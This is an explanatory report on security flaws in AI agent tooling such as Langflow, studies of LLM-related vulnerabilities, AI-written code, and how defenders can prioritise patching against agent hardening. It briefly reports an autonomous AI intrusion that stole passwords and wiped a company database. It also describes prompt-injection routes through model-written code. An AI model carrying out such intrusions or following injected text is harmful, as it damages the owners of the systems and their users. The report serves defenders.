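Langflow, an open-source program made by IBM, lets people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Attackers have exploited it repeatedly since 2025. According to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), developers, rather than a security team, usually run it, and an installation often starts as an internal prototype and later ends up on the public internet. The installation may hold keys to paid AI services, company databases and internal documents.

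| Flaw | Kind of mistake | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | missing login check, code injection | on CISA's list since 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | missing login check, code injection | on CISA's list since 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | unchecked name of an uploaded file | seen on VulnCheck's bait machines |
| CVE-2026-55255 | one user can get around limits on access to another's data or functions | on CISA's list since 7 July 2026 |
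| CVE-2026-9198 | code injection | on CISA's list since early August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | path traversal | attempts from 275 internet addresses in August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | a stranger can run code without logging in | attacks reported on 1 September 2026 |

Several public records and reports describe these flaws, including Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) and Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026). As described there, none of the flaws depends on how a language model behaves. The 2025 flaw and the March 2026 flaw share the same two weakness classes, so fixing the mistake in one place didn't stop it from appearing in another.

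On VulnCheck's bait machines, attackers who got in through Langflow stole credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and tried to reach other machines. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) describes a much more damaging intrusion at a company, which the security firm Sysdig investigated and named JadePuffer. A language model broke into an exposed server, collected passwords, moved deeper into the network, and encrypted and wiped the company's production database. Sysdig believes no person took part in running the attack. The attack method was new, or nearly so, but the model got in through an ordinary flaw.

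A fix often existed long before an attack. Langflow's developers had fixed the 2025 flaw by April 2025, but criminals used it in July 2026 to spread ransomware called EncForge, according to The Hacker News (2026). An update would have kept these attackers out. After a break-in, the owner also has to replace every key that Langflow could reach, because updating doesn't cancel stolen keys.

Owners also had plenty of time to fix the path traversal flaw, which exposed the key that Langflow uses to sign its logins. CrowdSec dates the public advisory to 20 March 2026 and the first matching attack attempt to 19 August, five weeks after someone published a ready-made test for the flaw. Most of the 275 addresses making the attempts belonged to rented Amazon servers in Dublin, so a few people may have made them all. CrowdSec couldn't confirm that any attempt succeeded.

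The developers were also slow to fix the file-upload flaw, which the security firm Tenable reported in January. The Stack (2026) says they took six months to acknowledge and fix it, but CrowdSec dates the fixed version to 14 April, so the delay may have been closer to three months.

KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that IBM disclosed four more flaws on 28 October. An attacker could exploit two of them without an account, and one of those two was a failed fix for an earlier login problem. Version 1.12.8, the last one affected, also had a setting on by default that logged in every visitor as an administrator with no password. The corrected version had been available since 22 October. Nobody had reported attacks using the new flaws by early November.

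Attackers have also exploited AI products other than Langflow. In September CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway to models from different companies, and Kestra, a program for automating workflows, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Young products that spread quickly tend to have flaws like these whether or not they involve AI. AI products differ mainly in how much access people give them while they are still immature.

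### 295 security advisories

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* provides a broader check on whether Langflow's mistakes are typical. It searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295. Of these, 226 affected packages whose main purpose was to run or connect language models, and 34 affected packages that people often use alongside them. The other 35 mentioned a language model but had little to do with the technology.

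Code injection was the most common class, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization had 22 each. In command injection, an outsider's input becomes part of a command the computer runs. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds stored data in a way that lets a malicious file run code. About 80% of the advisories had a fix when the researchers collected them, which suggests that developers mostly knew how to fix these flaws.

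Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories, drawn from the 260 with some connection to language models, using OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications. They worked separately before settling their differences, and their agreement was good. An advisory could have several labels, and 37 did. The researchers compared these labels with the weakness classes already recorded:

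| OWASP risk | Advisories out of 100 | Most frequent CWE class (advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain (flaws in components made by others) | 44 | operating-system command injection (9) |
| Excessive agency (a model with too much power to act) | 20 | command injection (8) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | command injection (5) |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | no limit on the use of resources (5) |
| Improper handling of model output | 12 | command injection (4) |
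| Data and model poisoning | 7 | unsafe deserialization (4) |

Missing authentication, the mistake in two of the Langflow flaws, appeared in six of the supply-chain cases. The poisoning row's label can mislead, because unsafe deserialization is a flaw in how a program loads a file. A programmer can correct it, unlike a backdoor that a model has learned from its training data.

The researchers found no new weakness class specific to language models, but their method made such a finding unlikely because each advisory's class came from the existing catalogue. A developer who met an unfamiliar mistake would probably choose the nearest available label, and the researchers would then count it as a familiar one. The study is good evidence that old labels fit most of these flaws reasonably well, but weaker evidence that none of them are new.

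The labels can also leave out how an attack works. An advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library, is labeled "code injection". That label correctly describes the faulty code but leaves out that the attacker's input arrives through a prompt template. A developer who looked only at the label might check the usual web forms and miss the template.

### Old mistakes that attackers reach through a model

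*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* addresses this problem by checking whether the attack has to pass through a language model. The researchers collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from three public databases, all in the 230 open-source components on Huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five security researchers then examined each vulnerability separately and traced the route from the attacker's input to the damage.

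The researchers judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities to be unrelated to language models. Another 75 were in systems that use language models, but the attack didn't need the model. Only 41, or 1.4% of the total, involved an attack through a model. The true number may be somewhat higher because they left out cases with too little evidence. But an earlier dataset they cite has a similarly low share, with 11 such cases among 1,229.

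The 75 flaws resemble those in conventional software, with many cases of path traversal, cross-site scripting and excessive resource use. The 41 are different, with code injection, SQL injection and two related injection classes making up 65.9% of them, and 51.2% are rated critical.

Both percentages come from a sample of only 41 flaws. The 51.2% represents 21 of them, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how this share compares with other flaws. In the abstract, the critical share is 15.5 percentage points higher than for other flaws in AI systems and 30.3 points higher than for conventional software, but in the results section the gaps are 28.8 and 35.1 points. All four figures show a higher critical share, so the 41 flaws probably are more severe, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

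Much of the severity comes from the kind of product. In 20 of the 41 cases, the program ran code or a formula that the model had written, and in another seven it ran a database query from the model. An attacker who controls what such a program runs can usually do a lot of harm, as with an ordinary code injection flaw.

These flaws combine an old coding error with a new way to trigger it. An early example, from 2023, was in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. One component answered maths questions by having the model write a short piece of code for each question and then running it. Running code from an untrusted source is one of the oldest mistakes in programming. But here the user typed an ordinary question, and the dangerous text didn't exist until the model wrote it, so a check on the user's input could find nothing wrong. The programmer may also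 have thought of the model's output as part of the program rather than as something a stranger could control.

One of the four Langflow flaws that IBM disclosed in October is of this kind. KIberblick explains that someone with a basic account could get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit a component containing operating-system commands. IBM rated this flaw 8.8 out of 10 and the two flaws that needed no account 9.8 each, so a flaw exploited through a model isn't always the most urgent to fix.

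Known fixes work on these hybrids, but not always the most obvious ones. A parameterised query doesn't help if the model writes the entire query, because there is no fixed form to protect. The developer can instead give the program a database account that can read only the tables it needs. Similarly, the developer can limit a component that answers maths questions to arithmetic, and can run a program that must execute arbitrary code on an isolated machine that stores no passwords. These are standard precautions for untrusted code, and they don't depend on the model detecting an attack.

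### AI entries in the weakness catalogue

MITRE has added several entries to CWE that mention AI specifically:

- CWE-1039, from 2018, covers recognition systems, such as image classifiers, that deliberately altered input can fool.
- CWE-1426, from July 2024, covers programs that don't properly check a generative model's output.
- CWE-1427, from November 2024, covers prompt injection.
- CWE-1434, from 2025, covers insecure settings for how a model generates its output, such as the amount of randomness.

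These are a few entries in a catalogue of more than 900. They show that MITRE and its advisers thought the older descriptions were too general to help developers, but they don't show that the mistakes themselves are new.

The LangChain flaw fits CWE-1426 quite well, because the component ran the model's output without checking it, but it also fits code injection, an entry that is many years older. CWE-1426 describes the missing check, while code injection describes how the damage happens. Four long-established injection classes cover about two thirds of the 41 flaws, so people mostly seem to choose the older kind of label. A count of AI-specific CWE labels would therefore miss most of the flaws that run through a model.

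Singh and colleagues also match improper handling of model output with two older classes and don't list CWE-1426. They match poisoned training data with weaknesses in verifying data's authenticity and digital signatures, but such checks would miss a poisoned web page that a supplier collected in good faith.

### How secure AI-written code is

AI also affects ordinary software by writing it. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, put the share of new code at Google written by language models at 25% by the end of 2024. They considered it an open question whether models write more bugs than people, fewer, or entirely new kinds, and complained that the field lacked useful measurements. (Aitel had joined OpenAI in 2024.)

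One of the larger tests appeared soon afterwards. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks, each of which had a secure solution and an insecure one. The models chose an insecure solution 45% of the time. The result varied enormously by class:

| Weakness class | Insecure solutions |
|---|---|
| Writing unchecked input into a log file | 88% |
| Cross-site scripting | 86% |
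| SQL injection | 20% |
| Weak cryptography | 14% |

The rate for SQL injection may be low because the code that models learn from contains many examples of parameterised queries. Preventing cross-site scripting, by contrast, requires knowing which values a stranger can influence. A short task may not make this clear, and a person given the same task might also miss it.

The 45% comes from tasks in which a known mistake was easy to make, and Veracode didn't ask the models for secure code, so the figure doesn't estimate how much AI-written code in use is insecure. Veracode also sells tools for finding such mistakes. Models have become much better at programming since then, but better programming skill doesn't automatically bring better security. Veracode found that newer models wrote working code more often but not safer code. Still, a model that can find decades-old flaws in other people's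 code can presumably find many of its own if someone asks it to look.

Veracode had no group of human programmers for comparison. In 2022, Asare and colleagues at the University of Waterloo made a more direct comparison using an early version of GitHub's Copilot. They gave it the code leading up to places where people had once introduced a vulnerability. Copilot repeated the human mistake about 33% of the time, wrote the corrected version about 25% of the time, and otherwise wrote something else. It was evidently not bound to repeat people's mistakes, but the experiment included only places where people had failed, so we can't tell from it whose code is safer overall, and it is far too old to describe current models.

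In a more recent test of AI-written repairs, the researchers who identified the 41 flaws that run through a model had five repair agents, each with four different models, try to fix the vulnerabilities in their dataset. They tested each patch for security and for whether the program still worked. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only one of the two kinds of test. The agents' first-attempt success rate was also 10.8% lower on average for these vulnerabilities than for conventional ones.

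Of the 20 combinations of agent and model, 16 fixed nothing on the first attempt in at least one category of flaw. The hardest categories contain only four to seven flaws each, so this result is less bad than it sounds. But developers still have a problem when a patch doesn't both fix the flaw and keep the program working. A patch that blocks the attack by disabling a feature will annoy users, and one that keeps the feature may leave the hole open. The usual tests of whether a program works would catch only the disabled feature. 1Password found similar failures in its smaller test of AI-written patches.

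None of these results points to a new class of mistake in AI-written code, though tests built around known classes would be unlikely to find one. The amount of code may matter more. If AI lets a company write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, it will have twice as many flaws. Aitel and Geer argue that removing one flaw is a real improvement when there are six but hardly matters when there are 6,000. If flaws are that common, preventing a whole class of them, for example with a library that always uses parameterised queries, will do more good than finding them one at a time.

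## What defenders should do first under each answer

Most organisations can't do everything that security specialists recommend, so they have to choose what to do first. If AI mainly speeds up attacks on old kinds of flaw, defenders already have the remedies and need to apply them sooner and in more places. If it mainly creates new kinds of flaw, they need to limit what AI systems can do, because some of those flaws have no complete fix.

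### If AI mainly speeds up old flaws

There are now far too many new CVEs for defenders to rush every patch. In June 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to fix some flaws within three days but gave them much longer to fix others. The order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), warns that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

Agencies sort each flaw by four questions:

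1. Is it on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
2. Can outsiders reach the affected machine from the internet?
3. Can attackers automate every step, from finding targets to breaking in?
4. Does a successful attack give total or only partial control?

CISA publishes its own answers to all but the second, which depends on how each agency has set up its machines. The answers produce these deadlines, according to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*:

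| | Listed, exposed | Listed, not exposed | Unlisted, exposed | Unlisted, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days, check for a break-in | 3 days, check for a break-in | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 3 days, check for a break-in | 14 days | 14 days | next major upgrade |
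| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | next major upgrade |

Whether a machine is exposed to the internet can matter as much as the flaw itself. For an unlisted flaw in the top row, taking the machine off the internet extends the deadline from three days to 60. It doesn't extend the deadline once CISA has listed the flaw, because an attacker already inside the network could also exploit the flaw.

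Better tools for writing exploits would shorten some deadlines even if the flaws stayed the same. If attackers learned to automate an attack that gives total control of an exposed machine, the deadline for an unlisted flaw would drop from 14 days to three. The patch-reading tool that Google's analysts found in November suggests this is already happening for web applications.

The directive lets agencies defer far more fixes than it requires them to rush. Paubox, which sells email security to healthcare organisations, cites CISA's analysis of one large agency, where only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This division seems sensible because attackers only ever use a few flaws. In September CISA (2026) also ended its weekly bulletin of new flaws, which relied on severity scores.

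The three-day limit will still be hard to meet. According to Paubox, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to finish was 43 days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the timelines, so there is no record yet of how well they meet them.

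Wiley Rein also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch. The first gap is large, because CISA hasn't listed most of the flaws that attackers tried on VulnCheck's bait machines. An agency should therefore take "unlisted" to mean only that CISA hasn't confirmed an attack, and check other lists too.

When no patch exists, the owner can disconnect the machine, restrict who can reach it or replace it. Replacement is usually the only lasting fix for a router or firewall that its manufacturer no longer supports, because the manufacturer won't patch flaws found later. AI makes those flaws cheaper to find, so such devices become more dangerous to keep.

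Software makers can save their customers some of this work by scanning their code and fixing flaws before release. Customers then don't have to patch those flaws, and attackers have no flawed version to compare with the fixed one. Makers can also write new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in five years, although much of the old code remained. The benefit varies by software and would have been small for curl. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent flaws such as a missing login check.

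### Matching flaws to machines

A patching deadline is useless to an owner who doesn't know that a flaw affects them. CVE records are supposed to help with this, and in September CISA published a framework for improving them. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the framework's four areas as programme governance, software industry participation, technical infrastructure and the content of the records. CISA proposes measures such as how often records need correcting, but it sets no targets or deadlines.

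*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes several experts who support the plan's aims but doubt the plan itself. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on identifiers for commercial software, says that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected product. Without one, a hospital's inventory software can't match a new flaw to the hospital's devices, so a person has to read the record. Staff could manage this, tediously, when there were 4,000 new records a month, but they can't with 17,000. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck says that CISA could already measure much of what it proposes but doesn't publish the figures.

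The US government is also setting up Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### What haste costs

Clearing a large backlog of flaws can take a lot of labour. Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to 3,000 existing staff to fix flaws that Mythos found, according to Kobie (2026) in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) puts the cost at more than $200 million, but this includes work on the bank's money-laundering controls, and the bank hasn't said how much it spent on each. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, expects the cost to fall once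 the initial backlog is gone. That depends on whether AI searches keep finding new flaws at the present rate.

Hurried patches can also break things. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple. According to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), the monitoring site Downdetector logged 6.4 million US outage reports in a week. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software, but Downdetector's head of research called the outages "a bit of a coincidence" and pointed to a falling trend.

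The known causes don't prove Warner right. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the FAA's trouble began when workers replacing copper cables flooded an older system with data. Chase cited a "software bug", and Apple cited an internal update. None of these is clearly a rushed security patch, though the bug or the update could involve one. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages.

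Better evidence comes from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Administrators can reduce this risk by installing an update on a few machines first, waiting to see whether they still work, and keeping a way to return to the old version.

Waiting also helps against tampered updates. A company that held every new version for a day would have avoided the altered Cline package. But waiting also leaves known flaws unpatched, and researchers had working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. The best compromise is probably to delay routine updates and rush only the security fixes for exposed machines.

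### If AI mainly adds new kinds

BOD 26-04 would do little about prompt injection because it starts from a CVE number, and a flaw in a company's own email assistant may have neither a CVE number nor a patch. The company has the most control over the risk when it decides what to connect the assistant to.

Defenders should first list what the assistant could do if it followed a stranger's instructions, then remove any access its task doesn't require. An assistant that sorts appointment requests needs access to one mailbox and the appointment calendar, but not to the finance director's messages. It should also have its own account, so administrators can restrict or close that account without affecting a member of staff.

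For actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a bill or deleting records, the company can require a person's approval. The approval has to happen somewhere the agent can't click. Requests should also be rare, because an employee who sees 200 a day will soon stop reading them.

Records of where data came from help mostly after something has gone wrong. If a company knows which website or supplier each training document and each saved agent note came from, it can find everything from a source that later proves hostile.

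Some uses may remain too risky even after these measures, as David C warned in the NCSC article. The hospital might well refuse to let an agent that reads strangers' email change patients' prescriptions, but it could still use the agent to draft a summary for a doctor.

Most of this work comes before a new agent goes into use and whenever someone connects another tool, whereas patching is continuous. But the limits make the agent less useful in daily work, as the tests of CaMeL showed, and employees may connect an unapproved agent if the official one is too restricted. Still, a company can usually postpone a new agent for six months with little loss, while it can't go that long without the firewall it already depends on.

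### Measures that help under both answers

Four familiar measures reduce the harm from old flaws and from agents:

| Measure | Against an attack on ordinary software | Against a misused agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | a stolen account opens fewer systems | injected text can start fewer actions |
| Separated networks | a break-in at the firewall doesn't reach patient records | the agent can't contact systems outside its task |
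| Inventories | staff can find every affected machine | staff can find every agent and the accounts it uses |
| Logs | investigators can trace the intruder | investigators can trace which text led to which action |

An organisation that can't decide which answer is right should start with a single inventory of its exposed devices and its AI agents. Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk* explains that BOD 26-04 already requires agencies to identify and tag every device that outsiders can reach. Adding agents and their permissions to that inventory would take little extra work. Ordinary logs are less likely to cover both old flaws and new ones, because they may show that an account sent a file but not that a hidden sentence in an email prompted an agent to send it.

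The remaining measures need the same people and money. At a small hospital, the administrator who tests patches probably also sets up the agent's permissions. Outside help is scarce. McMillan (2026), in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, reports that the specialists who investigate break-ins are so busy that they are turning clients away. Replacing old firewalls may also use up the money for testing an agent.

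### A hospital with two problems

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has unpatched edge devices (the firewalls and remote-access gateways between its network and the internet). It has also just started using an AI agent that reads email. Its administrators want to know which problem to work on first.

A simple way to compare the jobs is the expected loss avoided per hour of work:

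(chance of an attack before the work − chance after it) × cost of an attack ÷ hours of work

Suppose the hospital has a 10% chance of a break-in through its edge devices during the next year, and a break-in would cost $5 million. Patching all the devices takes 200 hours and lowers the chance to 2%. That reduces the hospital's expected loss by $400,000, or $2,000 per hour of patching.

The chance that someone misuses the agent during the year is 20%. Forty hours of work on its permissions, approvals and logs would lower this to 5%. The benefit depends on what the agent can reach:

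| What the agent can do | Cost of misuse | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Read one appointments mailbox and draft replies for staff to send | $20,000 | $75 |
| Also look up single patients and send replies itself | $400,000 | $1,500 |
| Also search all patient records | $2 million | $7,500 |

The edge devices are the first priority in the top two rows, and the agent is the first priority in the bottom row. The order changes when the cost of misuse exceeds about $530,000. The flaws are the same in all three rows, including how easily the agent can be fooled.

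Splitting the patching into smaller jobs changes the order again. Suppose the devices' administration pages are open to the internet, and closing them takes ten hours and lowers the chance of a break-in from 10% to 4%. That avoids $30,000 in expected losses per hour of work, so it comes first whatever the agent can do. The other 190 hours of patching lower the chance from 4% to 2% and avoid only about $530 per hour. Work on the agent should now come before the rest of the patching in the second row as well as the third.

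The same calculation shows when to skip testing. Suppose the hospital spends 60 of the 190 hours on tests, which lower the chance of a $200,000 outage from 30% to 5%. The tests avoid $50,000 in expected losses, or about $830 per hour. If they delay the patches by a week, the added risk of a break-in raises expected losses by only about $1,900. But if attackers are already using the flaw widely and the chance of a break-in that week is 2%, the delay adds $100,000 in expected losses, and the hospital should patch first. A three-day deadline makes sense in cases like this.

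A real hospital wouldn't know these chances, least of all the chance of someone misusing the agent, because few successful attacks on agents become public. Some conclusions depend less on these estimates than others. If limiting the agent lowered the chance of misuse by only a tenth as much as assumed, the work would still avoid $750 per hour in the bottom row and come before the remaining patches, but in the middle row it would avoid $150 per hour and come after them. The calculation also leaves out harm to patients, which could be severe if a break-in shut down the hospital's systems.

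Restricting the agent's access may reduce the expected loss the most for the effort involved. If the hospital limits the agent to the appointments mailbox instead of letting it search every record, the expected loss falls by $396,000 a year with almost no work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much staff time the search would have saved.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

On the hopeful view, defenders gain most from AI that finds flaws, because a software maker can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one fix protects every later copy. Mozilla's experience supports this. CBINEWS reports that Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in April that the company hadn't found any kind or complexity of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. If that holds, a software maker can find many of the flaws a very skilled attacker would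 have found later.

The supply of flaws in any one program is also finite, so the present flood might subside. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists a report from early November that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked. But Jason Clinton, deputy security chief at Anthropic, which sells models that find such flaws, reportedly warned the same month that far more were coming and that there wouldn't be time to patch critical infrastructure. The evidence so far favours Clinton, at least for software in general, because November had more new CVEs than any earlier month of the year and new searches keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed.

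The main objection to the hopeful view is that finding a flaw helps only those who can patch it. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detection had become "dramatically better" but correction had not improved as much. A published patch may even leave owners who are slow to install it worse off, since attackers can use it to find the flaw.

Each view is right about different people. Someone whose browser updates itself benefits from Mozilla's fixes without doing anything, and a company benefits in the same way when its email provider patches its own servers. A hospital with one administrator, who has to patch its gateways at night, gets the same warning as attackers and may act on it more slowly. At hospitals like this, attackers will probably gain more than defenders from AI's discovery of flaws until gateway makers install more of the fixes themselves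 or somebody pays for extra staff.

Money for finding flaws has so far been easier to get than money for fixing them. Anthropic's support for Project Glasswing was mostly free use of its model. Partners can use the model to write patches as well as to search for flaws, but someone still has to check and install the patches.
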